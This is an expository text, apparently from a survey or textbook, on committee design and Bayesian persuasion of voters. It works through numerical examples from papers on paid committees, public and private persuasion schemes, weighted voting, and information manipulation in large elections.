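Economists usually leave money out of committee design because few committees pay members according to how they vote. *Appointed learning for the common good* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada, 2022) studies payments that depend only on the vote margin, so nobody needs to know how any member voted or which policy turned out to be right. The rest of the population shares the cost of the payments equally. Members choose how precise their information is, as in Martinelli's model.

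For example, suppose 1,001 citizens appoint a committee of three from among themselves, and a signal that is right with probability 1/2 + x costs 3x². Without payments, each member's signal is right 58 percent of the time and the committee is right 62 percent of the time. Now suppose each member receives 3 if the vote is unanimous and nothing otherwise. If the other two members know the right policy and vote for it, the third matches them with probability 1/2 + x, so each extra unit of x raises her expected payment by 3. The marginal cost, 6x, stays below 3 until x = 1/2, when she is certain. All three become fully informed and the right policy always wins. Each of the other citizens pays about 0.009 for an improvement worth 0.38.

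Gersbach and colleagues find that such committees should be small but have more than one member. With only one voter, the margin is always the same, so a payment based on it cannot reward that member for learning. Citizens outside the committee can also keep their vote. If they vote after the committee, only the committee learns, and the others endorse its choice.

The advice changes if the designer can verify how much effort members put into learning, for example from recorded hours or written reports, and can share the cost of that effort among the whole population. Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada (2025) show that a small committee is then best when learning costs are ordinary or the population is large, and often a single person is enough. A large committee may be best when learning a little takes little effort but learning a lot takes a great deal.

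### Members who disagree

The members of all these committees want the same thing. Zhao (2018), in *Heterogeneity and Unanimity*, asked whether a designer should choose such people. In Zhao's model, the members all want the decision to match the facts but weigh the two possible mistakes differently, and everyone sees all the evidence gathered. For a given voting rule, a more polarised committee gathers more evidence.

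Suppose a reform has a 40 percent chance of being the right choice, and the member with the deciding vote will support it only if it is more likely right than wrong. Without evidence, he keeps the status quo. A colleague who loses 0.5 from either mistake then expects to lose 0.2, while a colleague who loses 1 from a missed reform and nothing from a bad one expects to lose 0.4. Conclusive evidence would remove either loss, so it is worth twice as much to the second colleague, who has more to gain from changing the deciding member's mind.

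In Zhao's best committee, overturning the status quo requires unanimity. One member leans moderately towards the status quo, and the others are extremely opposed to it. The moderate in effect decides alone, using evidence the others supply. Unanimity works for a different reason in Persico's model, where each of many similar jurors must expect to be decisive. Zhao's designer also does best to choose a moderate whose views differ somewhat from her own, because this can push the others to gather more evidence. In a model where a lobbyist also supplies evidence, *Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (2025) likewise favours giving the most demanding member sole control.

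Zhao's result relies on evidence being public. If members could keep evidence private, a committed reformer who found a reason to keep the status quo would want to hide it, and a decisive member who suspected this would discount the reformer's reports. The design therefore works better for committees whose members commission studies that everyone can read than for those whose members report private impressions.

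### When members settle on another equilibrium

Most of these results assume that members play the equilibrium the designer has in mind. There is often a worse equilibrium in which everyone votes the same way without learning, as in Martinelli's elections. This can also happen when the designer asks members one at a time, because if everyone reports "guilty" without learning, no single report changes the verdict. The rule that sometimes overturns 3–2 votes doesn't prevent this either, since it never overturns a 4–1 majority.

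Payments for unanimity can make matters worse. In the example with three paid members, each receives 3.25 after costs if all of them learn, counting the benefit of the right policy. If they all vote for A without learning, each receives 3.5 on average, because they collect the payment, avoid the cost of learning and are still right half the time. Gersbach and colleagues exclude this outcome by assuming that uninformed members vote at random, arguing that anonymous voting makes collusion difficult. But members would need little collusion to agree to vote for whichever policy is listed first on the ballot.

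Koriyama and Szentes give a stronger guarantee, since their bound covers every equilibrium in which members choose whether to learn. But they assume that members pool their evidence honestly and act on it, which rules out a committee that convicts regardless of what its members have found.

Allowing abstention removes the worst equilibrium in the jury example, in which nobody learns. If uninformed jurors abstain and nobody else has learned, a juror who learns decides the case alone. Her signal is then worth 0.25, far above its cost of 0.06, so at least one juror will want to learn. But if exactly one juror learns, the others still have no reason to. A designer who appoints three jurors hoping for a correct verdict 84 percent of the time may therefore get one only 75 percent of the time, the same as with a single judge.

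## Evidence designed by a politician who knows the voters' preferences

Voters often cannot choose where their evidence comes from. Jurors do not decide which forensic tests the police run, and shareholders may vote on a takeover after reading a report that the chief executive commissioned. Whoever orders the investigation may want a particular result and can design the investigation to get it. The models below call this person the sender and assume that the sender knows how much evidence it takes to persuade each voter. In most of them, voters have no evidence except what the sender supplies.

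### Persuading a single voter

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) starts with a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. In the voting version, one voter chooses between A and B. She thinks α is 30 percent likely, and her threshold of doubt is one half. The sender wants her to choose A in either state.

Without evidence she chooses B. If the sender revealed the state, she would choose A 30 percent of the time. The sender can double that with a test that always favours A in state α and does so three times in seven in state β. The probability of a favourable result is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, with half coming from each state, so after a favourable result she considers the states equally likely and votes for A. (Indifferent voters in these models side with the sender. If they did not, a slightly more accurate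 test would win them over.) After an unfavourable result she knows that the state is β and votes for B. So A wins 60 percent of the time, although she knows that it is the right policy only 30 percent of the time and that the sender designed the test to win her vote.

No other test gives A a better chance of winning. A rational voter's belief after a test, averaged over the test's possible results, must equal her belief before it. If she could predict that the test would on average make her more confident of α, she should already be more confident. Let q be the probability that she ends up giving α a probability of at least 0.5. Her average belief is then at least 0.5 × q, and it must equal 0.3, so q is at most 0.6. In general, if her prior p is below her threshold y, A wins with probability at most p/y.

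Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that the sender can produce any spread of beliefs with this average. Spreading beliefs helps him here because good news changes her vote, and after bad news she votes as she would have anyway.

The voter gains nothing from the test, because she is right 70 percent of the time, as she would be if she ignored it and voted for B. A stricter voter gets better evidence. If her threshold were 0.75, the sender would have to limit favourable results to 40 percent, and she would be right 90 percent of the time. The first voter would therefore do better if the stricter voter decided for her.

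All this depends on the sender committing to a test before he knows its result and reporting the result whatever it is, as the law requires of Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor. If the sender could instead look at the state and then choose what to tell the voter, he would always tell her that the test favoured A, and she would learn nothing. A sender who knows the truth and cannot commit therefore has to persuade voters by other means.

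### One public test for many voters

When everyone sees the same test result, everyone ends up with the same belief. Suppose three voters want A in α and B in β, the prior probability of α is 0.3, and the voters need to believe α has a probability of at least 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, respectively, to vote for A. Under majority rule, the politician has to convince only the middle voter, so A wins 0.3 / (2/3) = 45 percent of the time. Under unanimity, he has to convince the strictest voter, so A wins 0.3 / (3/4) = 40 percent of the time. Unanimity forces him to provide a more accurate test, so the right policy wins 90 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent under majority rule.

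With more than two states, the sender can also exploit disagreements among voters. The opening example in *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara 2016) has three voters and three equally likely states, a, b and c. A proposal needs two votes to pass, and the status quo is worth 0 to everyone. The proposal is worth 1.1 to voter 1 in state a, to voter 2 in state b and to voter 3 in state c, and −1 to the other two voters in each state.

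Without evidence, each voter expects (1.1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −0.3 from the proposal, and all three reject it. If they knew the state, two of them would always reject it. But the politician can commission a test that rules out one of the two false states and reveals nothing more. If the state is a, the test rules out b half the time and c half the time. When it rules out c, voters 1 and 2 each have an even chance of gaining 1.1 or losing 1, so each expects to gain 0.05. They approve the proposal over the objections of voter 3, who is certain to lose.

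Every result produces a majority of this kind, so the proposal passes in every state. Each voter's expected payoff before the test is therefore −0.3, compared with 0 if the politician had tested nothing. Each result is true and each pair of voters responds to it correctly, but the voters lose on average because the politician can win over a different pair with each result.

### Voters who would agree if they knew the truth

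The voters in that example have conflicting interests. Alonso and Câmara show that a majority can lose from the politician's test even if everyone would vote the same way under full information. Suppose a reform may work, be wasteful or do harm. All three voters want it only if it works and rank the three cases in the same order, but they differ in how much they mind waste and harm.

| | The reform works (30% likely) | It is wasteful (20%) | It is harmful (50%) |
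|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | +1 | −1 | −4 |
| Voter 2 | +1 | −1.9 | −2 |
| Voter 3 | +1 | −0.5 | −1 |

Voter 1 is fairly tolerant of waste but dreads harm, while voter 2 dislikes both about equally. Voter 3 is the easiest to convince, so the politician needs her and one of the others. His best test has three possible results:

- The first result occurs whenever the reform is wasteful and in two thirds of the cases where it works. Voter 1 is then indifferent, because the two possibilities are equally likely. She and voter 3 approve.
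- The second occurs in the remaining cases where the reform works and in a tenth of those where it is harmful. It is twice as likely to work as to do harm, so voter 2 is indifferent. She and voter 3 approve.
- The third occurs only when the reform is harmful, and everyone rejects it.

The reform passes 55 percent of the time, although it works only 30 percent of the time. Compared with having no test, voter 1 expects to lose 0.10 and voter 2 to lose 0.18, while voter 3 expects to gain 0.15. Neither voter 1 nor voter 2 regrets their choice when they are in the winning pair, but both are harmed by the choices of pairs that exclude them.

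More generally, if a proposal needs k votes, but not everyone's, at most k−1 voters can gain from the politician's test. If k of them gained, he could make the test a little less informative and win more often without losing their support. Under simple majority rule, a majority therefore never gains, and it strictly loses whenever the politician's best test has to win over different coalitions.

### Why voters may want a stricter rule

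Under unanimity, the politician cannot use different results to win over different coalitions, because every favourable result must convince all the voters. In the first example no evidence could do this, since each voter would need to think her own state at least 48 percent likely. The proposal never passes, and each voter gets 0 instead of −0.3. In the reform example, the politician's best test under unanimity gives a favourable result whenever the reform works and in 79 percent of the cases where it is wasteful. The reform passes 46 percent of the time and never when it is harmful. Voter 1 expects to gain 0.14, voter 2 breaks even and voter 3 expects to gain 0.22. All three do better than under majority rule, including the voter who was always in the winning pair.

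Alonso and Câmara prove that if a majority would reject the proposal without evidence, a majority is at least as well off under unanimity as under simple majority rule. If voters also rank the states in the same order, a majority likes any supermajority rule at least as much as simple majority. If, in addition, all voters would agree under full information, as in the reform example, every voter likes unanimity at least as much as any other rule.

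These results depend on voters being initially sceptical. If a majority already favours the proposal, unanimity may simply block it. When sceptical voters disagree about which states justify approval, a stricter voting rule brings better evidence but may also reject proposals that some of them would want.

Voters also cannot choose a new rule for each proposal. Alonso and Câmara suggest stricter voting rules for recurring issues where the sender's bias is predictable, such as criminal trials, where prosecutors tend to favour conviction more than jurors do. In principle, voters could do better still by keeping majority rule and threatening to reject any proposal whose test was not fully informative. But this threat is harder to enforce than a voting rule, and the politician could doubt it, because a majority would want to approve a proposal after a favourable result from a good but imperfect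 test.

This result contrasts with Feddersen and Pesendorfer's, in which unanimity did worse than majority rule. Their jurors each have a signal, and the evidence is the same under every voting rule. Alonso and Câmara's voters have no private information, so a voter learns nothing by supposing that her vote is decisive, and each votes for the policy she prefers. Unanimity combines scattered evidence badly but leads a biased source to provide better evidence. Real juries face both problems, and neither model shows which matters more.

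### Private messages and the meaning of a tie

When the sender can advise each voter separately, voters have private information, so a tie becomes informative. The sender chooses how the messages are correlated across voters, and therefore what voters can infer from a tie. This gives him far more power than a public test does.

Suppose again that state α has a prior probability of 0.3 and that three voters decide by majority rule. All three want A in α and B in β, and their thresholds can take any values strictly between 0 and 1. The sender commits to the following scheme and randomly chooses which voters receive the less common advice.

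| State | How often in that state | Advice | Winner if voters obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 99% | A to all three | A |
| α | 1% | A to two, B to one | A |
| β | 99% | A to all three | A |
| β | 1% | B to two, A to one | B |

The ballot of a voter who is advised to choose A matters only if the other two voters split. When all three receive the same advice, the other two both vote for A. When the state is β and she alone is advised to choose A, the other two both vote for B. They split only when the state is α and one of them is advised to choose B. Her vote therefore matters only in α, so she should vote for A.

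A voter advised to choose B can reason the same way. If the state is α, the others both vote for A and her vote does not matter. If it is β, the other two split, and she should vote for B. Obeying is therefore each voter's strict best response when the others obey.

If every voter follows the advice, A wins 99.3 percent of the time, compared with at most 60 percent under a public test when the thresholds are one half. The voters are right only 30.7 percent of the time, although they would be right 70 percent of the time if they ignored the sender and voted for B. A voter advised to choose A still thinks β is about 70 percent likely. She votes for A because the sender has designed the advice so that her vote is decisive only in the rare cases where the advice is correct. By making those cases even rarer, he can bring his chance of winning as close to 100 percent as he likes.

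The same construction works for any odd number of voters, with a bare majority replacing the pair. Heese and Lauermann extend the idea to large electorates where voters have their own signals and the sender does not know individual voters' preferences.

The scheme has two weaknesses. There is another equilibrium, which voters would much prefer, in which everyone ignores the advice and votes for B. The scheme also fails if voters compare messages before voting, because they would either find that all three received the same advice, which leaves α about 30 percent likely, or learn the state for certain. In both cases they would choose at least as well as without the sender.

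The scheme also fails if voters face a small penalty for supporting A, such as the displeasure of colleagues or constituents, whether or not their votes are decisive. A voter advised to choose A is decisive only about once in 500 times, so she will refuse if the penalty exceeds 0.2 percent of what the right policy is worth to her. *Pivotal persuasion* (Chan, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) includes this penalty in its model. The sender still does better with private messages than with public ones when voters' penalties differ, and under his best scheme voters with smaller penalties are more likely to support A when it is wrong. But he cannot be certain that A will win if no voter would choose A unpersuaded when deciding alone, as Chan and colleagues noted in a 2018 working paper.

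### Exploiting differences between voters

*Discriminatory Persuasion* (Chan, Li and Wang, 2015) presents an earlier model without voting costs. It rules out the scheme above by requiring instead that the more voters the sender advises to choose A, the stronger the combined evidence for α in their messages. The scheme violates this requirement because advice to choose A is weaker evidence for α when it reaches all three voters than when it reaches only two. The requirement would hold naturally if the sender ran a set of separate tests and showed each voter a selection of the results.

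Even under this restriction, private messages work better than public ones if voters have different thresholds. For the voters with thresholds of 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, a public test that just convinces voter 2 leaves voter 1 more convinced than she needs to be. With private messages, the sender can use this slack to form several winning pairs of voters. The table gives the probability of each combination when the prior is 0.3.

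| Voters with advice to choose A | State is α | State is β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 18.75% | 15% |
| 2 and 3 | 11.25% | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 3.75% |
| None | 0 | 51.25% |

When voter 1 is advised to choose A, she thinks the two states are equally likely, which is just enough for her to vote for A. Voters 2 and 3, when given the same advice, think α is 67 percent and 75 percent likely, so they also vote for A. When A wins, it gets exactly two votes, so each of those votes is decisive, and supposing that the other two voters are tied does not change a voter's belief. A voter advised to choose B thinks α is at most 22 percent likely, so she is content to vote for B. A wins 48.75 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent under a public test.

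The gain comes from the cases where voters 1 and 3 elect A in state β. Voter 3 would not follow advice to vote for A if she received it only in those cases, so the sender also pairs her with voter 2 in some cases where A is the right choice, and she cannot tell which pair she is in. If voters 1 and 3 could talk to each other, they would discover that the state is β.

### When the rule is unanimity

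Private messages lose their advantage if A needs every vote and the voters agree on which choice is right in each state. A voter's choice then matters only when all the others vote for A, so each voter must find A acceptable assuming that the others were also advised to choose it. A can therefore win no more often than if the sender had to persuade only the strictest voter. With a prior of 0.3 and thresholds of one half, A wins at most 60 percent of the time, however the sender correlates the messages.

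Bardhi and Guo (2018), in *Modes of Persuasion Toward Unanimous Consent*, studied a sender who needs every voter to approve a project that can be good for one voter and bad for another, when the voters' interests are correlated. If each voter's evidence can depend on how the project affects everyone, the sender's best scheme leaves the most demanding voters indifferent, while more lenient ones strictly gain. If each voter's evidence can depend only on how the project affects her, some voters approve without any evidence, some learn their own interest exactly, and others learn it only partly. The most demanding voters receive high-quality information because their consent is the hardest to obtain.

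### Why the messages have to be linked

These schemes work only if the messages are correlated. Wang (2015), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Multiple Receivers*, considered a sender who runs the same kind of test separately for each voter. A favourable result is more likely in α than in β, and the results are independent given the state. Wang proved that such private tests never help the sender more than a public one and can help him less.

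With three voters, thresholds of one half and a prior of 0.3, the politician does best by relying on two voters and letting the third always vote for B. Each test always favours A in α and does so 65.5 percent of the time in β. The first two voters therefore both receive favourable results in β with probability 0.655² = 3/7, the same as in the single-voter test, and A wins 60 percent of the time. The third voter is right to ignore her own result because her vote affects the outcome only when the other two split, which happens only in β.

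The sender cannot do better by persuading all three voters to follow their test results. If tests always favoured A in state α, the other two voters could split only in β, so a voter who assumed they had split would choose B even after a result favouring A. To prevent this, the tests must sometimes favour B in α too. A then wins at most about 40 percent of the time.

Independent private tests also allow other equilibria, including one where everyone votes for B regardless, whereas a public test has only one equilibrium outcome in Wang's model. Running several tests doesn't hurt the sender if everybody sees all the results. With three tests, he can design each one to favour A about 75 percent of the time in β. All three then favour A 3/7 of the time in that state, and A again wins 60 percent of the time overall.

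### Voters who do not think about ties

The scheme that almost guarantees a win for A does not work on sincere voters, because a sincere voter who remains 70 percent sure of β votes for B. Arieli and Babichenko (2019) studied private persuasion assuming that each person's payoff depends only on the state and her own choice. *Persuading Voters* (Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti, 2019) extends this model to elections with any number of states and candidates.

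With the prior of 0.3 and thresholds of one half, the sender can advise each sincere voter to choose A whenever the state is α and in 3/7 of the cases where it is β. If he advises them independently, two or more of the three receive this advice in β 39 percent of the time. He does better if, in β, he gives it to exactly two voters or to none. If he advises a random pair in 9/14 of the β cases, each voter still receives the advice in 2/3 × 9/14 = 3/7 of them, and A wins 75 percent of the time overall. With many voters, advising a bare majority in this way raises this to nearly 90 percent. If the prior were above one third, a large electorate would always elect A.

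The table compares the sender's best chances with three voters, in the equilibrium that suits him best.

| How the sender informs voters | Strategic voters | Sincere voters |
|---|---|---|
| One public test | 60% | 60% |
| Independent private tests | 60% | 58% |
| Linked private messages | As close to 100% as he likes | 75% |

In this example, strategic voters are easier to manipulate than sincere ones, but the scheme that works on sincere voters fails on them. It advises all three voters to choose A when the state is α and only two when it is β. A voter's choice matters only if the other two votes are tied, which can happen only in β, so a strategic voter would choose B even when advised to choose A. The sender therefore needs to know how voters reason as well as how much evidence they want.

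Independent messages are more powerful if sincere voters have some evidence of their own. In the model of Gradwohl and colleagues, the two states are equally likely, and each voter in a large electorate has a signal that is right 55 percent of the time. A social media platform sends every voter a message for A if A is better, and sends the same message to 70 percent of voters if B is better. A voter whose own signal points to B but who receives a message for A still thinks A is 54 percent likely to be better. Everyone therefore follows the platform's message, and A wins in both states. Without the platform, the right policy would almost certainly win, by Condorcet's theorem. With the platform, when B is better, a single voter would choose B 30 percent of the time, but a large electorate never would.

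The platform can win even when its messages lean against A. Suppose it sends messages for B to 47 percent of voters when A is better and to 57 percent when B is better. Each message is such weak evidence that people vote for B only if both their own signal and the message favor B. Only 31 percent of voters vote for B when B is better, and 21 percent when A is better.

Voters' own evidence limits what the platform can achieve. The scheme that always favours A when A is better works only if voters' signals are right less than two thirds of the time. If signals are more accurate than that, the platform must send messages for B in both states. Suppose messages and signals are each right with probability q, and people vote for B only if both point to it. B's vote share when it is better is then q². Once q exceeds about 0.71, that share is above one half, and no scheme of independent messages can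 elect A in both states.

### Unequal voting weights

In shareholder meetings and some international bodies, some voters have more votes than others. *Information design for weighted voting* (Kerman and Tenev, 2024) considers a chief executive who wants shareholders to approve a takeover. The shareholders believe it has a one-in-three chance of being profitable. They vote sincerely and approve if they think the chance is at least one half. The chief executive can therefore recommend approval to each of them whenever the takeover is profitable and in half the cases where it is not, and they will still follow the recommendation.

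Suppose one shareholder has three votes and four others have one each, so approval takes four of the seven. In half the cases where the takeover is unprofitable, the chief executive can persuade the large shareholder and one small one, choosing each small shareholder equally often. Each small shareholder is then persuaded in only an eighth of the unprofitable cases, which makes it possible to persuade all four together in another three eighths. The takeover fails only in the remaining eighth, so its overall chance of approval is 1/3 + 2/3 × 7/8 = 11/12.

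If one small shareholder sells to another, so that the votes are 3, 2, 1 and 1, the chance falls to 8/9. If she sells to the large shareholder instead, that person has four votes and decides alone, so private messages are useless and the chance is 2/3, the same as with a public test.

Kerman and Tenev prove that, when voters are sincere, public communication is the sender's best choice exactly when some voter has a veto. In the United Nations Security Council, for example, the five permanent members can veto substantive resolutions but not procedural ones, so a lobbyist could gain from private messages only in procedural votes. Private messages can often help the sender when voters are strategic, too. In that case, he does better to persuade slightly more voters than he needs, so that no single voter is decisive.

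Kerman and Tenev also show that concentrating votes in fewer hands does not always weaken the sender.

### How hard it is to find the best scheme

*Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* (Castiglioni and Gatti, 2020) gives an example in which the sender's candidate always wins if the sender uses private messages but never wins if the messages are public. Seven sincere voters choose between two candidates, and there are three equally likely states. Two voters gain 0.5 from the sender's candidate in the first state and lose 1 in the others. A second pair gains only in the second state, a third pair gains only in the third, and the seventh voter always gains.

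The candidate needs four votes. In each state, the sender advises the three voters who gain, and one of the other four chosen at random, to support the candidate. A voter in one of the pairs who receives this advice has a 2/3 chance of being in her good state. Her expected payoff is 2/3 × 0.5 − 1/3 × 1 = 0, just enough for her to obey, so the candidate always wins. With a public message, all voters would share the same belief, and at least two pairs would have to support the candidate. Each pair would need to think its own good state at least 2/3 likely, but two different states cannot both be that likely.

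Private schemes are also easier to compute. For each voter, the sender only has to choose how often to give the advice in each state, subject to one condition that makes her willing to follow it. He can then coordinate the messages so that a winning number of voters get the advice together as often as possible. Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti showed in 2019 that an algorithm can find the best private scheme in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Castiglioni and Gatti proved the same for elections that a candidate wins by carrying most districts.

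A public message gives all voters the same belief, and that belief has to convince enough of them. When there are many possible states of the world, this requires finding a large group of voters whose demands are compatible. Castiglioni and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time method can guarantee any fixed fraction, however small, of the best possible winning probability unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The same difficulty arises when the sender can send one message to each district.

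Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti (2020), in *Public Bayesian Persuasion*, found that the problem remains hard even if voters will follow advice slightly against their interests. Under a standard conjecture, the time needed still grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, though more slowly than exponentially. Polynomial-time methods exist if the sender also accepts a scheme that falls slightly short of the required number of votes.

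These results concern the hardest cases and the guarantees a method can give, so they offer voters little protection. With two states, the best public test is easy to find because the sender only has to convince the voter whose support completes the majority. With many states, a politician may settle for a message that works well enough. The private schemes are easy to compute only if the sender knows every voter's preferences and can reach each voter separately. In a large election, that information is probably harder to obtain than the computing power.

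## Private messages to a large electorate with its own information

Most of the senders described so far know how much evidence each voter needs, and most of their voters have no evidence except what the sender supplies. In a national election, a politician can hardly know every voter's preferences, and voters learn about policies from many sources. Heese and Lauermann, in a 2025 article in the *Journal of Political Economy*, ask what a sender can do under these conditions. In their model, each voter has a private threshold of doubt and a signal of her own, and each side has some partisans. Without a sender, Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theorem applies, and a large electorate almost certainly chooses the full-information outcome. The sender knows the state but not the voters' thresholds or signals. He sends each voter one additional message, using a rule that the voters know.

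### Why public and independent messages fail

A public message moves every voter's belief in the same way, so it only changes their common prior. The theorem holds for every prior strictly between 0 and 1, so the election still produces the full-information outcome. It also does so if the message reveals the state.

For example, suppose there are 101 voters and the prior is even. A fifth of them are A-partisans, a fifth are B-partisans, and the rest have thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each voter's own signal is right 79 percent of the time. A's expected vote share is then 60 percent in α and 40 percent in β, and the right policy wins about 98 percent of the time. Now a politician publishes a test result that makes α 90 percent likely. If everyone voted sincerely, A would get 66 percent of the vote even in β. Strategic voters notice that a tie is now more likely in β, where the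 race is closer, and this offsets most of the effect. A's expected share rises only to 62 percent in α and 42 percent in β. When the state is β, B still wins 94 percent of the time, and the remaining effect disappears as the electorate grows.

Messages that are independent across voters, given the state, fail because each one works like a second private signal. They give voters better evidence, and the theorem applies to that evidence too. In Gradwohl and colleagues' model, the platform could mislead a large electorate with independent messages only because voters were sincere. To change the result of a large election among strategic voters, a sender must use private messages that are correlated across voters.

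### Any outcome, in some equilibrium

Heese and Lauermann prove that, whichever policy the sender wants to win in each state, some rule for sending private messages has an equilibrium in which that policy wins with probability approaching one as the electorate grows. This holds even if the sender wants B to win in α and A to win in β, the reverse of the full-information outcome. The theorem assumes that both sides have partisans, that neither group of partisans makes up half the electorate, and that no voter's own signal is conclusive.

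The rule for reversing the outcome uses three messages, a, b and z, and a small probability ε, which Heese and Lauermann set at 1/n for an electorate of 2n+1 voters.

| | State α | State β |
|---|---|---|
| True case (probability 1 − ε) | Everyone gets a | Everyone gets b |
| Empty case (probability ε) | Almost everyone gets z, a few get b | Almost everyone gets z, a few get a |

In the empty case, each voter independently receives message a or b with a probability of only ε², and message z otherwise. Message z is equally likely in both states, so it carries no information about the state. Message a nearly always means the state is α, and message b nearly always means it is β. Yet in the equilibrium that reverses the outcome, almost all nonpartisans with message a vote for B, and almost all those with message b vote for A.

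### Reading a message backwards

For a voter with message a, either the state is α and everyone else has the same message, or the state is β and nearly everyone else has message z. She wants to know which is more likely if the other votes are tied.

These numbers are illustrative and not from Heese and Lauermann. Take the 101 voters above, with an even prior and ε = 1/50, and suppose the others behave as the equilibrium requires. In the true case in α, only the A-partisans vote for A, so A's share is 0.2. In the empty case in β, nearly every voter has only her own signal, so A's share is 0.4, as it would be without a sender.

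Before she thinks about ties, the voter should trust her message. In α, she gets message a with probability 0.98. In β, she gets it with probability 0.02 × 1/2,500. The odds that it is true are therefore

0.98 / (0.02 × 1/2,500) = 122,500 to one.

If A's share is q, the probability that the other 100 votes split evenly is proportional to (q(1−q))^50. A tie is therefore more likely in the empty case than in the true case by a factor of

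((0.4 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.8))^50 = 1.5^50,

or about 640 million. Dividing this by 122,500 leaves odds of about 5,200 to one that her message is false and the state is β. Her own signal can change these odds by less than a factor of four, so she votes for B unless she is an A-partisan or very close to being one.

Voters with message b reason in the same way and vote for A. Almost everyone votes against a true message, so the race is lopsided in the true case. A tie therefore suggests the empty case, which in turn leads voters to vote against their messages. In this example the wrong policy wins about 98 percent of the time, as often as the right one would without the sender. In the true case, every voter is almost certain which policy is better but expects the other one to win.

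With a single voter, the sender's power was limited because the voter's beliefs after a test must average out to her prior. Beliefs must still average out to the prior here, but voters act on what they would believe if the vote were tied, and ties are too rare to affect that average much. In the example, the chance of a tie is about one in a hundred in the empty case and one in 60 billion in the true case.

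The next table shows how the inference changes with the size of the electorate if the vote shares stay at 0.2 and 0.4 and ε is 1/n.

| Voters | Odds that message a is true, before considering a tie | How much likelier a tie is in the empty case | Odds that message a is false, given a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 7,600 to 1 | 3,300 times | 0.4 to 1 |
| 61 | 26,100 to 1 | 192,000 times | 7 to 1 |
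| 101 | 122,500 to 1 | 640 million times | 5,200 to 1 |
| 201 | 990,000 to 1 | 4 × 10^17 times | 400 billion to 1 |

The odds in favour of the message grow roughly like n³, while the evidence from a tie grows exponentially. In a large enough electorate, the evidence from a tie therefore always outweighs the message, as long as the race is closer in the empty case than in the true one.

Mandler found that a slight doubt about how often signals are right can keep an electorate from aggregating its information. The sender in Heese and Lauermann's model creates such a doubt deliberately. Voters know how good their own signals are, but they are not quite sure what other voters have been told.

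### What the sender can do without

When the sender knows voters' preferences, the advice schemes rely on assembling coalitions of exactly the right size. Heese and Lauermann's sender does not need to know those preferences. The same message rule works for every prior, distribution of thresholds and quality of voters' signals that the theorem allows, because voters' adjustments keep the race closer in the empty case.

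In the empty case, nearly everyone is in the same position as in an election without a sender. As in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theorem, voters offset any imbalance until A's lead in α equals B's lead in β. These leads are smaller than if everyone knew the state, because some voters with z remain in doubt and vote for the wrong policy. In the earlier example with 30 percent A-partisans and 10 percent B-partisans, A gets about 51 percent in α and 49 percent in β in the empty case. In the true case, where voters act against their messages, A gets 30 percent in α and 90 percent in β. The sender could use the same messages without knowing that A has more partisans. He does not need to know the voting rule either, since the messages also work under any supermajority rule that partisans alone cannot settle.

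The sender does not have to know the state. Heese and Lauermann (2019), in *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Large Elections*, considered a sender who has only a noisy signal and wants the winning policy to depend on it. When voters' signals are equally reliable in both states, the sender's signal needs to be only as informative as two voters' signals combined. If voters' signals are right 60 percent of the time, a sender whose signal is right 70 percent of the time is informed enough. Ten thousand such voters could together identify the state almost with certainty, yet the sender can make them elect whichever policy he prefers based on his much weaker signal.

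The sender's ability to commit also matters little. Suppose he announces his rule but is bound by it only with some probability, and otherwise sends whatever he likes. A prosecutor facing a single judge would then have reason to lie, but a sender who wants to reverse the outcome has little reason to. Voters who get message a elect B, so when the state is α he wants everyone to get a, and the rule already tells him to send it almost every time. He would rather break the rule only in the rare empty case.

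If ε is 1/50 and the rule binds him only 10 percent of the time, he can announce that when bound he will produce the empty case 20 percent of the time. The empty case then occurs 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 percent of the time overall, as the scheme requires, and voters behave as before. This works whenever the probability of being bound is greater than ε, which shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows.

The scheme can also describe a source that normally tells the public the truth but can occasionally be corrupted by a manipulator. Heese and Lauermann suggest that the best way to manipulate an election may therefore be to spread doubt about the quality of news, and about how other people have received it, instead of slanting all of it one way. *Troll Farms* (2024) offers a different reason for mixed messages. In its model, coordinated social media accounts imitate genuine sources, and their operator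 sends messages both for and against the government, aiming the favourable ones at voters who would otherwise oppose it. Researchers have found real troll farms posting on both sides, but this fits either explanation, so it is not good evidence that anyone uses Heese and Lauermann's scheme.

### Small groups and sincere voters

The theorem concerns large electorates, but Heese and Lauermann give an example with only 11 voters. The sender wants A in both states, and α has a prior probability of one third. Thresholds are evenly spread, there are no partisans, and voters' signals are right two thirds of the time. The rule differs slightly from the one above. In the empty case, a few voters get message b if the state is α, but nobody gets a false message if it is β. Message a therefore proves that the state is α, and message b suggests the same if the vote is tied. With ε = 1/15, A wins more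 than 93 percent of the time, compared with about 27 percent without the sender. Heese and Lauermann do not know which rule is best for a given number of voters, so the sender may be able to do better.

Many people probably do not ask what a tie would imply, so in a second example 40 percent of the 199 voters are sincere. The prior for α is 0.4, signals are right 60 percent of the time, and the sender again wants A in both states. With probability 1 − ε he sends everyone the same ordinary message, whatever the state. Otherwise he sends everyone z, except that in α each voter has a tiny chance of getting the ordinary message instead.

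A strategic voter who gets the ordinary message concludes that, if the vote is tied, she is probably one of the few who got it in the empty case, which can happen only in α, so she votes for A. A sincere voter learns almost nothing from the message and relies on the prior and her own signal. In β, A gets about 38 percent of the sincere votes and nearly all the strategic ones. That is about 75 percent of all votes, and A wins about 99 percent of the time. By the same arithmetic, A would lose its majority in β if more than about 80 percent of voters were sincere.

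Reversing the full-information outcome is harder, because sincere voters believe their messages and vote for the right policy. In the illustration with 101 voters, if a share s of the nonpartisans are sincere, A's vote share in the true case in α is 0.2 + 0.6s. When s is above one third, A's vote share exceeds 0.4, so the race is no longer closer in the empty case, and the reversal fails however large the electorate is. The example with 199 voters therefore does not show that every outcome in the theorem is still possible with that many sincere voters.

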